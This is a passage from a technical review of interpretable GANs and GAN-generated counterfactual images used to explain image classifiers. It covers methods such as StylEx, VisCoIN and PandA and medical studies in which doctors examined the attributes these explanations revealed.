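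The third test swapped whole faces. A swap succeeded if ArcFace, a face-recognition network, matched the person in the edited image to the person in the image that supplied the face. Across 2,000 pairs, interpretable StyleGAN succeeded 90.25% of the time, compared with 89.2% for FSGAN, 87.4% for SimSwap and 85.45% for FaceShifter, three methods designed for swapping faces. The lead over FSGAN is 21 pairs, which could easily be chance.

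The comparison also favours interpretable StyleGAN because that model generated all the test images. It could exchange the feature maps behind both faces, while the other methods had only the finished pictures. The tests included no real photographs. The researchers used someone else's reimplementation of FaceShifter because the original code wasn't available.

All three tests lack an important baseline. Li and colleagues could have sorted the units of an ordinary StyleGAN into 24 groups with the same mixture model, exchanged those groups, and measured the results. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the local control comes from the new training and how much the original generator already had.

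### The cost in image quality

The modified generators produce worse images by the usual measure:

| Generator | FID before | FID after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, 128 × 128 | 12.86 | 18.81 | 46% |
| BigGAN, 64 × 64 | 41.81 | 56.74 | 36% |

The increase of almost 6 points for StyleGAN is larger than the 3.64-point improvement from NVIDIA's previous face generator to the original StyleGAN on FFHQ, although that comparison used different photographs and much larger images. This makes it hard to accept Li and colleagues' description of the StyleGAN images as only "a bit" less realistic.

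The table doesn't show which change caused the damage. The researchers also added a layer operation to StyleGAN and restarted BigGAN's discriminator, but they report no results for generators with these changes and without the interpretability terms.

They also tried to repair poor images by applying Langevin dynamics to the latent vectors. The faces in their examples look better, but the FID over the whole set rose further, to 19.42 for StyleGAN and 57.72 for BigGAN. They take this as a sign that measuring realism automatically is still difficult. The FID may also have risen because the procedure moves many latent vectors towards similar high-scoring feature maps and so reduces variety, which FID penalises. The scoring model was also not trained on photographs, so its scores are an uncertain guide to realism.

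### A region is only one kind of concept

The extra training terms depend only on where units are active. This suits a nose or a chin, but many visual concepts don't have a region of their own. Age affects skin, hair and the shape of the face together, and lighting affects the whole image. Li and colleagues list their method as unable to change global attributes such as age in their comparison of face-editing methods.

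Different concepts can also occupy the same region. StyleSpace has separate channels for an ear's shape, an earring and the hair over the ear, but units for these would all be active in almost the same place. A method that sorts units by location therefore has little basis for separating them. It could identify the ear region without distinguishing the earring from the ear.

The exchanges also change only a part's shape. In StyleGAN, colour depends mostly on style values in later layers, which the method doesn't modify. Transferring a mouth therefore copies its shape but not its lipstick colour. The comparison of methods lists moving parts to new positions among the interpretable GAN's abilities, but the paper reports no experiment on this.

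Li and colleagues avoid labels on principle, because annotations reflect how people understand images and can't show what a GAN represents internally. But their method also relies on a preset definition of a concept, as a region that only one group of units draws, and it changes the generator until its units fit that definition. The new units may be easier to read, but they no longer show how the original generator drew a face.

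The training is indeed "without annotation", but the researchers still choose the number of groups, look at the results and decide that a group represents the mouth. The evidence for the claim that the method works for many kinds of GAN comes from two generators, both trained on faces.

### Local control by other means

A method that leaves the generator unchanged can also find parts without labels. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, arrange a layer's feature maps for one image as a table Z_i, with a row for each unit and a column for each position. They then approximate this table as a product:

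$$Z_i \approx A\,\Lambda_i\,P^{T}$$

Each column of P is a part, a map of positions, and each column of A is an appearance, a pattern of activation across all the units. Λ_i gives how much of each appearance image i has at each part. A and P are the same for all images, so an edit can keep the part "ear" and change which appearance fills it.

To find A and P, the researchers minimise the reconstruction error and set any negative entry in P to zero. The objective also pushes the columns of P to be at right angles. Maps without negative values can't overlap if they are at right angles. For example, the maps (0, 2, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 1) have a dot product of zero because no position is active in both.

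Oldfield and colleagues tested their method on five datasets and five generators: BigGAN, Progressive GAN and three versions of StyleGAN. In every generator they found an appearance for "background", which let them remove an object and fill the gap with suitable surroundings. They could also change the colour or texture of a part, such as a cat's ears. In their main comparison, their method took 0.87 minutes to train, compared with 177 minutes for StyleSpace.

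Ordinary generators therefore contain parts before any retraining, so the control missing from the 2022 study matters more. But each appearance in this method mixes many units, so the method doesn't give single units a clear meaning. The parts in P are also shared across images, like the centres in the mixture model, and the researchers add a step to refine them.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *LinkGAN*, do change the training, but they link regions to latent numbers instead of units. They assign some of the numbers in w to a chosen region, which a mask M marks with ones, and add this penalty:

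$$\lambda_1\lVert M \odot (G(w + \alpha p') - G(w)) \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\lVert (1-M) \odot (G(w + \alpha p) - G(w)) \rVert^2$$

p is a random change to the assigned numbers only, p′ is a random change to all the other numbers, and α sets the strength. If the assigned numbers affect anything outside the region, or the other numbers affect anything inside it, the penalty rises.

This method lowers image quality less than the interpretable GAN's training does. On StyleGAN2, the FID rose from 3.98 to 5.00 for FFHQ faces, from 2.95 to 3.09 for cars and from 3.82 to 3.97 for churches. The method also works on images that aren't aligned, such as pictures of churches and cars, where the researchers linked some of the numbers to a fixed half of the image. With masks from a segmentation network, they also linked numbers to the church or car itself, wherever it appeared. With one set of numbers per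 eye, Zhu and colleagues could open one eye in a real photograph and leave the other unchanged. But they have to choose the region before training, by drawing a box or naming a category that the segmentation network can label, so the method doesn't discover the concepts it controls.

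## Using a GAN to show what drives an image classifier

Researchers can use a generator to study another network, such as a classifier, by producing counterfactual images. This may be the best reason to want an interpretable generator, because classifiers contribute to decisions such as medical diagnoses, while few people need to know which GAN unit is responsible for noses.

A useful counterfactual image looks real and differs from the original in a few ways that people can name. Adjusting the pixels directly by following the classifier's gradient can change its decision without a generator, but this usually produces an adversarial example, an image with slight changes that flip the decision and mean nothing to people. A random photograph of a dog doesn't explain why a classifier labelled another photograph "cat", because the two differ in almost everything. The first GAN methods produced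 realistic edits, but they changed many attributes at once.

### One direction for everything: GANalyze

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, studied what makes a picture memorable. A network called MemNet can predict this as a score, but the score comes without reasons. The researchers looked for a single direction θ in BigGAN's latent space that changes the score by any chosen amount α:

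$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,y,\alpha}\Big[\big(A(G(z+\alpha\theta,\, y)) - (A(G(z,y)) + \alpha)\big)^2\Big]$$

A is the scoring network and y is BigGAN's class label. Suppose an image scores 0.6 and α is 0.2, so the target is 0.8. If the edited image scores 0.7, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. Training adjusts only θ and leaves both networks as they are.

On test images, the score rose by 0.68 for each unit of α, where perfect control would give 1. As α increased, objects became larger, rounder and more central, backgrounds became simpler, and colours became brighter and often redder. Dogs' eyes sometimes became more expressive. The researchers confirmed all of these trends with measurements except the change in the eyes, which they did not measure.

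These changes show what MemNet responds to, but they may not affect what people remember. To test this, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed people long series of generated images, each for 600 milliseconds, and asked them to press a key whenever an image repeated. In their statistical model, raising α from −0.2 to 0.2 slightly more than doubled the odds that people recognised a repeat, so MemNet's score does capture something that affects human memory.

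But the direction changes size, position and colour together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. The researchers trained another direction to change only the object's size, and chose steps that enlarged objects about as much as before. Over the full range of these steps, the odds of recognition rose by only about 19%. Size therefore seems to account for a small part of the effect, although the researchers matched the enlargement only roughly.

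*Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) looks for several directions per property. It reports a slope of 0.901 for memorability, compared with 0.522 for GANalyze. For aesthetics, it reports 0.615, compared with 0.268 for GANalyze, but the original GANalyze paper reported 0.72. Whether the newer method improves on GANalyze for aesthetics therefore depends on which GANalyze measurement is used.

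GANalyze also works only on generated images, because it has no encoder.

### Turning the score up and down: progressive exaggeration

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, added an encoder and trained a new GAN for the classifier they wanted to explain. For a photograph x, the method produces

$$x_\delta = G\big(E(x),\, c_f(x,\delta)\big)$$

E is the encoder, f is the classifier's probability for one class, such as "smiling", and δ is the change the user wants in that probability. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, and c_f is the number of the bin that contains f(x) + δ. With ten bins, a face with a smile probability of 0.25 is in the third bin. To see what would raise the probability to 0.85, the user asks for the ninth bin. Going through the bins in order gives a series of faces that gradually smile more.

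The discriminator pushes the generator to make these images look real. A second loss penalises any difference between the requested probability and the classifier's probability for the new image. Two reconstruction losses train the generator to return the original photograph when the user asks for no change, and to recover it from an edited version. Training needs the classifier's outputs and gradients but no access to its internal layers.

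For smiles, the images had an FID of 35.8, compared with 106.3 for xGEM, an earlier method whose type of generator tends to produce blurry images. A face-recognition network matched the edited face to the original person in 85.3% of cases for smiles and 72.2% for age. Singla and colleagues also applied the method to chest X-rays.

To test whether the method could reveal bias, they trained one smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling person was a man, and another on balanced photographs. They then used a separate gender classifier to count how often an explanation changed the person's apparent gender:

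| Classifier | Edits that add a smile | Edits that remove a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 12% | 35% |
| Trained on balanced data | 7% | 8% |

The difference is clear when the edits remove a smile and small when they add one. People found the bias much harder to see. Asked whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose "smile and gender" in only 12.5% of cases for the biased classifier. Singla and colleagues report 93.75% accuracy on this bias detection task because they count "smile" as correct for both classifiers, but for the biased classifier, "smile and gender" would have revealed the bias. They acknowledge that the bias is much easier to see beside explanations of an unbiased classifier, which users normally wouldn't have.

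*DISSECT* (2021) criticizes progressive exaggeration for finding only one way to change a classifier's decision. If a classifier uses both glasses and wrinkles to judge age, the older version of a face that the method generates may have both, and the user can't tell how much each contributed.

### StylEx: training the generator with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) aims to change one attribute of an image at a time. StyleSpace suited this goal because many of its channels already control a single attribute. But an ordinary StyleGAN is trained without the classifier. If a classifier relies on a small sign of disease in a retina, a generator trained only for realism may never produce that sign, and editing its images then can't show that the sign affects the classifier's output.

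Their method, StylEx, therefore trains a generator, a discriminator and an encoder together, with the finished classifier C as part of the process. The encoder turns a photograph x into a latent vector w. The classifier's output C(x) is then added to w, and learned linear transformations turn the combined vector into style values. From these, the generator draws a new version of the photograph, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)). The total loss is

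$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term is the usual contest with the discriminator, and the second is a standard StyleGAN2 term that regularises the generator. The third makes x′ resemble x, both in its pixels and by LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance. It also requires the encoder to give x and x′ similar latent vectors. The last term makes the classifier treat the two images alike:

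$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two outputs are the same and increases the more they differ. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of "cat" and a 0.1 probability of "dog". If the rebuilt image gets 0.5 for each, the loss is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. The generator can lower this loss only by restoring whatever made the classifier confident, even if that detail covers few pixels and hardly affects the other losses.

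### How AttFind chooses attributes

After training, a search called AttFind looks for the StyleSpace coordinates that affect the classifier most. To explain the class "dog", it starts with images that the classifier doesn't label as dogs and works as follows:

1. Change each coordinate in each image, once upwards and once downwards, and record how much the logit for "dog" rises. A logit is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability.
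2. Average each effect over the images. If a coordinate raises the average in both directions, ignore it, because its effect is inconsistent.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
4. Remove every image whose logit rose by more than a threshold t, since this coordinate is enough to explain it.
5. Repeat with the remaining images.

According to the paper's text, the search stops when it has found M coordinates or when no images remain. The printed algorithm joins its two loop conditions with "or" instead of the "and" this rule needs, so taken literally, it would continue past M coordinates as long as any images were left.

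Removing explained images can change which coordinates the search selects. Suppose there are three images and three coordinates with these effects on the logit, and the threshold is 2:

| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.87 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

AttFind selects a first and removes images 1 and 2. On image 3, the only one left, b raises the logit by 2.2 and c raises it by 1, so AttFind selects b next. Coordinate c has a larger average effect than b over all three images, but it doesn't explain any of them by itself. Ranking by that average would have selected a and c and left image 3 unexplained.

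With 100 images and the 9,088 coordinates of a large StyleGAN2, the first step of the search would require about 1.8 million edited images. This step needs to run only once, however, because removing an image changes the averages but not the individual effects.

The selected coordinates explain the classifier's behaviour over many images. To explain its decision about one photograph, Lang and colleagues either test each coordinate separately and show those with the largest effects, or change several together, repeatedly adding the coordinate with the most influence given the changes already made, until the decision flips. For one plant leaf, three changes had little effect individually but together flipped the decision between "sick" and "healthy".

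### Do people recognise the attributes, and do they flip the decision?

Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on classifiers of faces, animals, leaves and retinas. For cats and dogs, the leading attributes included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears. For leaves and retinas, the leading attributes matched known signs of disease. The researchers stress that the edits show what changes the classifier's output, and that this may reflect a bias in its training data rather than a real difference between the classes.

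A user study compared StylEx with an ordinary StyleGAN2 whose coordinates were ranked using the method of Wu and colleagues. Participants watched two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two other animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Classifier | Ordinary StyleSpace selection | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.960 |
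| Perceived age | 0.850 | 0.983 |
| Cats or dogs | 0.650 | 0.933 |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 0.910 | 0.916 |

People recognised StylEx's attributes more reliably than ordinary StyleSpace attributes for faces and animals, but there was almost no difference for leaves. A second group described single attributes in one to four words, and everyone used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's leading attribute. For all but one of StylEx's attributes, every description shared a word, compared with fewer than half of the ordinary StyleSpace attributes. These tests show that people can recognise the attributes and tell them apart, but not whether the explanations help people predict what the classifier will do with a new image.

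The researchers also changed up to ten of the leading attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped. The middle column shows AttFind on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier:

| Classifier | Ordinary StyleSpace selection | AttFind, ordinary training | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
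| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

For faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from the search. An ordinary StyleGAN2 already has coordinates that change apparent age and gender, and training it with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. The training is necessary for retinas, because without it the classifier labeled every generated retina healthy, so there was no sign of disease to add or remove.

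Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was rarely enough to flip the classifier's decision. Flipping it for 94% of the images took 40 attributes, and an explanation with 40 parts is much harder to use than one with three.

Wu and colleagues' selection method was at a disadvantage in this test because it finds what distinguishes groups of images, and a classifier may ignore many of those differences. The test also doesn't show which part of the special training matters, because the version without that training lacks both the classifier loss and the classifier's output as an input.

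A high flip rate doesn't prove that the visible change caused the flip. The classifier loss trains the generator to reproduce anything the classifier responds to, which could include patterns that people can't see. The user study makes this less worrying, but it tested recognition separately from the effect on the classifier.

### VisCoIN: putting the generator inside the classifier's explanation

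StylEx leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for attributes in the generator. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) instead build a new classifier that predicts from a list of learned concepts, and use a GAN to display those concepts. Garg and colleagues (2024) had already put a GAN into this kind of classifier. According to Parekh and colleagues, that GAN had to be trained alongside the classifier, which makes training difficult, and the method still illustrated concepts with the photographs that activated them most.

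VisCoIN starts with an existing classifier f and an existing generator G, changes neither, and uses no concept labels. A small network turns f's internal features into 64 concept activations for faces, or 256 for birds and cars. A single linear layer predicts the class from these activations, and a "concept translator" turns them into a latent vector from which G rebuilds the photograph.

Because the last step is linear, each concept's contribution to a prediction is its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. A concept with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3, and one with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. Dividing each by the largest contribution gives relevances of 1 and 0.67. To find out what a concept means, the user multiplies its activation by up to 4 and compares the new image with the first reconstruction. For one species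 of bird, this enlarged the red eye.

Parekh and colleagues measure faithfulness by setting to zero every concept whose relevance exceeds a threshold, then generating the image again:

$$FF_x = g(\tilde{x})_{\hat c} - g(x_{\text{rem}})_{\hat c}$$

g is the new classifier, ĉ is the class it predicted, x̃ is the normal reconstruction and x_rem is the image without the relevant concepts. If the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the score is 0.3. The table gives the median over 1,000 images with a threshold of 0.1, and includes FLINT, an earlier concept-based classifier with an ordinary decoder:

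| Measure | Young or old faces | 200 bird species | 196 car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original classifier | 87.71% | 80.56% | 82.28% |
| Accuracy, FLINT | 87.25% | 77.20% | 75.95% |
| Accuracy, VisCoIN | 87.71% | 79.44% | 79.89% |
| Faithfulness, random concepts | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| Faithfulness, FLINT | 0.254 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Faithfulness, VisCoIN | 0.267 | 0.251 | 0.161 |

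VisCoIN is at most 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the original classifier. Its faithfulness is about the same as FLINT's on faces but far higher on birds and cars. However, this comparison depends heavily on image quality. In another test on birds, VisCoIN classified 58% of its own reconstructions correctly and FLINT only 4.5%. If a reconstruction already gets almost no probability for the right species, removing concepts can't lower that probability much further. FLINT's low faithfulness on birds may therefore mean that its decoder produces unrecognisable birds, even if FLINT identified the relevant concepts correctly.

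The 58% is also well below VisCoIN's 79.44% on photographs, so its reconstructions lose information that the classifier uses. They also contain information that plays no part in the prediction. With StyleGAN2, the concept activations determine only nine of the 14 latent vectors that control an image. The other five come from additional numbers that only help to rebuild the photograph.

Like StylEx, VisCoIN has a loss that rewards reconstructions that the classifier classifies the same way as the photograph. Without this loss, faithfulness on birds at a threshold of 0.2 fell from 0.146 to 0.001. Doubling its weight raised faithfulness to 0.236 but made the reconstructions look less like the photographs (LPIPS distance rose from 0.545 to 0.607). Parekh and colleagues suggest that too much weight may make the generator add spurious features that the classifier responds to, which would raise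 the faithfulness score while making the images less trustworthy.

Some concepts still combine several attributes. One concept for older faces changed squinting eyes and a beard together. When the researchers replaced StyleGAN2 with Progressive GAN, faithfulness on faces rose from 0.171 to 0.37 at the same threshold of 0.2. They think this may be due to stronger changes in the images. One of the Progressive GAN concepts they show also combined attributes, changing both the smile and hair length.

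### Predicting concepts from StyleGAN's own features

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the classifier's usual features with the generator's latent codes. Its method, GenCBM, first trains a StyleGAN and an encoder on medical images. The encoder converts each image into 14 vectors of 512 numbers. Linear layers reduce each vector to 32 features and combine these to predict labelled concepts, such as abnormalities in a chest X-ray. An image counts as abnormal if the model predicts at least one of the 14 abnormalities.

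This design removes one possible mismatch, because the prediction and the edited image both come from the same latent code. It also makes the encoder more important, because if the encoder fails to capture a faint shadow on a lung, the concept predictor cannot detect it.

The main measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the concepts and raises few false alarms. Averaged over seven skin-lesion concepts, GenCBM scored 63%, the same as Derma, a method that also learns from regions marked by people. On chest X-rays, it scored 39%, the same as a standard concept bottleneck model. The generator's features therefore predict about as well as ordinary ones, so their main benefit would have to be better explanations.

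To show where a concept appears in an image, GenCBM moves the latent code along the concept's direction by several amounts. After each edit, it compares the result with the unedited reconstruction and marks the pixels that changed most. The final map keeps the pixels marked in five or more edits. This tends to remove changes that appear only after a large edit, which are more likely to involve related attributes.

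The paper claims that these maps are more accurate and detailed than those of five other methods, but its evidence is a set of example images. It reports no localisation score, although the marked regions in the skin data would have allowed one, and it has no equivalent of VisCoIN's faithfulness test. Part of the fine detail also comes from the procedure, which marks at most about 5% of the pixels at each step, so the maps look precise even when a concept affects a large area.

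The researchers also replaced StyleGAN's latent codes with those of a diffusion-based autoencoder, and the skin concepts became harder to predict. They argue that a diffusion model rebuilds an image partly from its noise input, so the code alone may lack details that the concepts depend on. The result fits this explanation, but it comes from one dataset and one diffusion model.

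## What doctors and neuroscientists learned from GAN explanations

A recognisable edit that flips a classifier's decision may show a sign of disease, but it may also show a camera setting or a habit of the patients. Telling these apart takes knowledge from outside the image. In several studies, doctors compared the generator's changes with what they knew about the disease and about how hospitals take such pictures.

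### Signs of disease, eyeliner and exposure

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers. Each classifier answers a yes-or-no question about photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, or chest X-rays. Doctors can answer some of these questions from the same images, such as whether a patient has a cataract, but they aren't trained to answer others, such as whether the patient smokes.

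The researchers first used an automatic filter to narrow down the 5,952 StyleSpace channels. They discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining channel by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, and kept it if the classifier's predicted probability moved by more than 0.15, in a consistent direction, in enough of the images. This threshold was usually about 10% of both classes or 20% of one, and the researchers adjusted it by hand for each classifier. The filter left 42 attributes, and a panel of experts discussed 15 of them.

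| Images | Question | AUC | Attributes found | Attributes discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Outside of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Outside of the eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
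| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers wanted classifiers with an AUC above about 0.8, to be sure there was something to explain. Four of the eight classifiers fall short of that, and the ones for smoking and blood sugar barely reach 0.7.

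Seven people judged the chest X-rays, only one of them a radiologist, and eight judged the eye images, two of them ophthalmologists. The others included engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in how people use computers, and several panel members were also authors of the paper. Going by the panel's notes, seven of the 15 attributes were known signs, five probably came from how the data was collected or who the patients were, and three had no clear explanation.

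Signs that doctors already knew serve as a check on the method. The cataract classifier responded to pale spokes in the lens and to a dimmer red reflection from the retina, both of which ophthalmologists look for. The blood-pressure classifier responded to narrower arteries, and the classifier for abnormal chest X-rays to an enlarged left side of the heart.

For low haemoglobin, one attribute was medical (fainter blood vessels on the white of the eye), but another was thicker eyeliner. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the eyeliner edit also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier was probably using makeup as a clue to sex. Eyeliner affects the classifier's output but doesn't cause anaemia. Attributes that look more medical may not be causes either, and Lang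 and colleagues state that they did not design the method to assess causality.

The classifier rated darker, overexposed chest X-rays as more abnormal. (The abstract mistakenly refers to underexposure.) The panel suspected that the cause was portable X-ray machines, which staff use at the bedside of sicker patients and which produce more variable exposures. If so, the classifier has learned a pattern that reflects hospital routine, and its accuracy could drop where that routine differs.

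The panel could check some of its guesses against the data. One attribute of the blood-sugar classifier was a pale ring around the cornea. Before they knew how it affected the prediction, the doctors expected a thicker ring to go with higher blood sugar, since both become more common with age. In fact, a thicker ring lowered the prediction. The images came from a screening programme that refers patients with serious diabetic eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remain may be unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age in the same dataset supported this explanation.

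Higher collarbones lowered a race classifier's predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, which the panel expected to be more common for Black patients because they have higher hospitalisation rates. In this dataset, however, bedside X-rays made up 68.9% of Black patients' images and 75.9% of White patients' images. The classifier may therefore be using collarbone height to recognise a bedside X-ray, although the paper calls for further investigation.

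The three unexplained attributes could lead to new medical findings. Paler eyelid margins made the model more likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar, possibly because diabetes affects oil glands in the eyelid. More visible blood vessels behind the retina made it more likely to predict male sex, the opposite of what earlier research suggested. More prominent bones made it more likely to predict Black race, but the panel declined to call this biological because nutrition and environment also affect bone density. The paper leaves all three for later studies to test.

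The figure of seven known signs out of 15 doesn't show how often StylEx finds real signs, because one expert for each type of image chose which of the 42 attributes the panel would discuss. These choices depended partly on how clear and physiologically plausible the attributes looked, which favours known signs. Lang and colleagues also report that experts could see some changes clearly but could not explain them.

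### Dermatologists who did not know the classifier's verdict

In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a stricter procedure in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from smartphone apps that anyone can download.

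DeGrave and colleagues modified progressive exaggeration. In the original method, the discriminator compares an edited image with real images that received the requested score from the classifier. If photographs with a high melanoma score often contain a ruler, the generator may learn to add rulers even though the classifier ignores them. DeGrave and colleagues let the discriminator compare edited images with any real photograph, which removes this pressure to add rulers. They also reduced the weight of the reconstruction loss from 100 to 3 so that the edits were large enough to see.

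For each of the five classifiers, the generator turned the same 192 photographs into pairs of images, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Of these photographs, 100 came from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 92 from ordinary cameras. A photograph was included only if, for every classifier, the pair had no visible artifacts and its two images fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, independently compared the 960 pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant. For the first 100 pairs, they described every difference in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add to it.

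Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it usually appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type of image absent from this academic classifier's training set of ordinary photographs. Other differences that match medical practice were irregular pigment networks, more colours and a blue-white veil over the lesion.

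Several classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. Brown spots, hair, skin texture and a pink tint changed their outputs, sometimes in opposite directions for different classifiers. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the dermatoscope pairs. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing these background features as common signs of melanoma.

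The researchers confirmed the effect of pinkness without using the generator. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images looked more benign to DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, and more malignant to Scanoma, as the edited pairs had suggested. DeepDerm's output changed the most, dropping by 0.17. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a GAN explanation described the classifier correctly, because it doesn't depend on what the generator can produce. However, it covers only one attribute. No similar formula can add an irregular pigment network and leave everything else unchanged, so the paper goes too far when it treats the experiment as validating the other attributes.

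The malignant versions often had darker background skin, especially for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. This could mean that the classifiers rate lesions on dark skin as more dangerous, or it could reflect lighting or camera settings, which the generator may have mixed together with skin tone. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since cameras often reproduce their skin colour less accurately.

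Agreement with doctors was a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy. When the dermatologists chose which image in a pair looked more like melanoma, they agreed most often with Scanoma, although other classifiers were more accurate.

The frequency of an attribute also doesn't show how much the classifier depends on it, since a subtle change that dermatologists rarely notice could have a large effect. In a follow-up paper, *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes* (2024), Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues study how classifiers recognise race, age and sex in medical images. According to the abstract in Stanford's list of publications, the signals they identified account for about 15% of the classifiers' performance in radiology and 42% in dermatology. A list of recognisable attributes can therefore be correct and still leave out most of what a classifier uses.

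### Heart failure on chest X-rays

Hasenstab, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating clinical features on chest radiographs for medical image exploration*, studied a network that estimates a blood marker of heart failure from a chest X-ray. They trained a StyleGAN-based generator and an encoder on X-rays from more than 15,000 patients at the University of California, San Diego. Unlike StylEx's generator, this one was trained without the classifier. To make a healthy patient's X-ray look like one with heart failure, the researchers shifted its latent vector in the direction from the average for patients without heart failure to the average for patients with it. For quantities such as the blood marker, they found the direction by regression instead. They repeated the calculation 100 times with the latent vectors shuffled among the images, and displayed only the pixel changes that were too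 large to be chance.

Two radiologists who co-wrote the paper interpreted the results. As the true value of the marker rises, the outline of the heart grows, the blood vessels of the lungs widen and the chest wall becomes less dense. As the network's estimate rises, the heart and chest wall change in the same way, but the vessels change less. The network may therefore underuse the vessels, a known sign. A saliency map that highlights the whole chest would not show this.

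The researchers also edited the X-ray of a patient whose marker the network had overestimated, until the network's estimate matched the blood test. The edit made the heart smaller and the chest wall denser. Because both changed at once, the edit doesn't show that either change alone would have been enough.

The role of the chest wall is the least certain of these findings. The same method showed that the chest wall becomes less dense with age and looks denser in X-rays from General Electric machines than in those from Carestream machines. The network could therefore be responding partly to age or to the machine. Hasenstab and colleagues didn't test this, although they could have compared patients of similar age on the same machine. Their images were only 256 × 256 pixels, too coarse to show the thin lines that fluid in the lungs can cause.

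### Whether the images help clinicians

In these studies, experts judged what the edited images show. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), radiologists likewise assessed whether a StylEx-based method produced clinically relevant changes in chest X-rays. Whether such images help doctors make better decisions is a separate question, and the most direct evidence on it comes from generators that are not GANs.

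*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) used an autoencoder. Two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, half of which were false alarms, on a five-point scale. They rated each prediction once with three kinds of saliency map and once with an animation that gradually removed whatever the classifier had responded to. A useful explanation would raise confidence in the correct predictions and lower it in the false alarms.

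With the animations, the radiologists' confidence rose by 0.15 points for correct predictions and by 0.04 points for false alarms, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. The animations therefore made the radiologists slightly more trusting without helping them catch errors overall. The animations worked better for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 points for false alarms. In some of these false alarms, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass, and the animation made this obvious by shrinking the port. But masses were one of six conditions and had only 20 false alarms, so this result needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

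Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, tested 26 medical students and 16 doctors with images from a variational autoencoder. They saw a real X-ray and two edited versions of it, and used a slider to indicate which version showed a given condition, such as pneumonia. Their average score was 67, where 50 is the middle of the slider and 100 is complete confidence in the right answer. In a separate diagnostic task, they were significantly more accurate on real X-rays than on generated ones. The edited images convey the disease, but less clearly than real ones.

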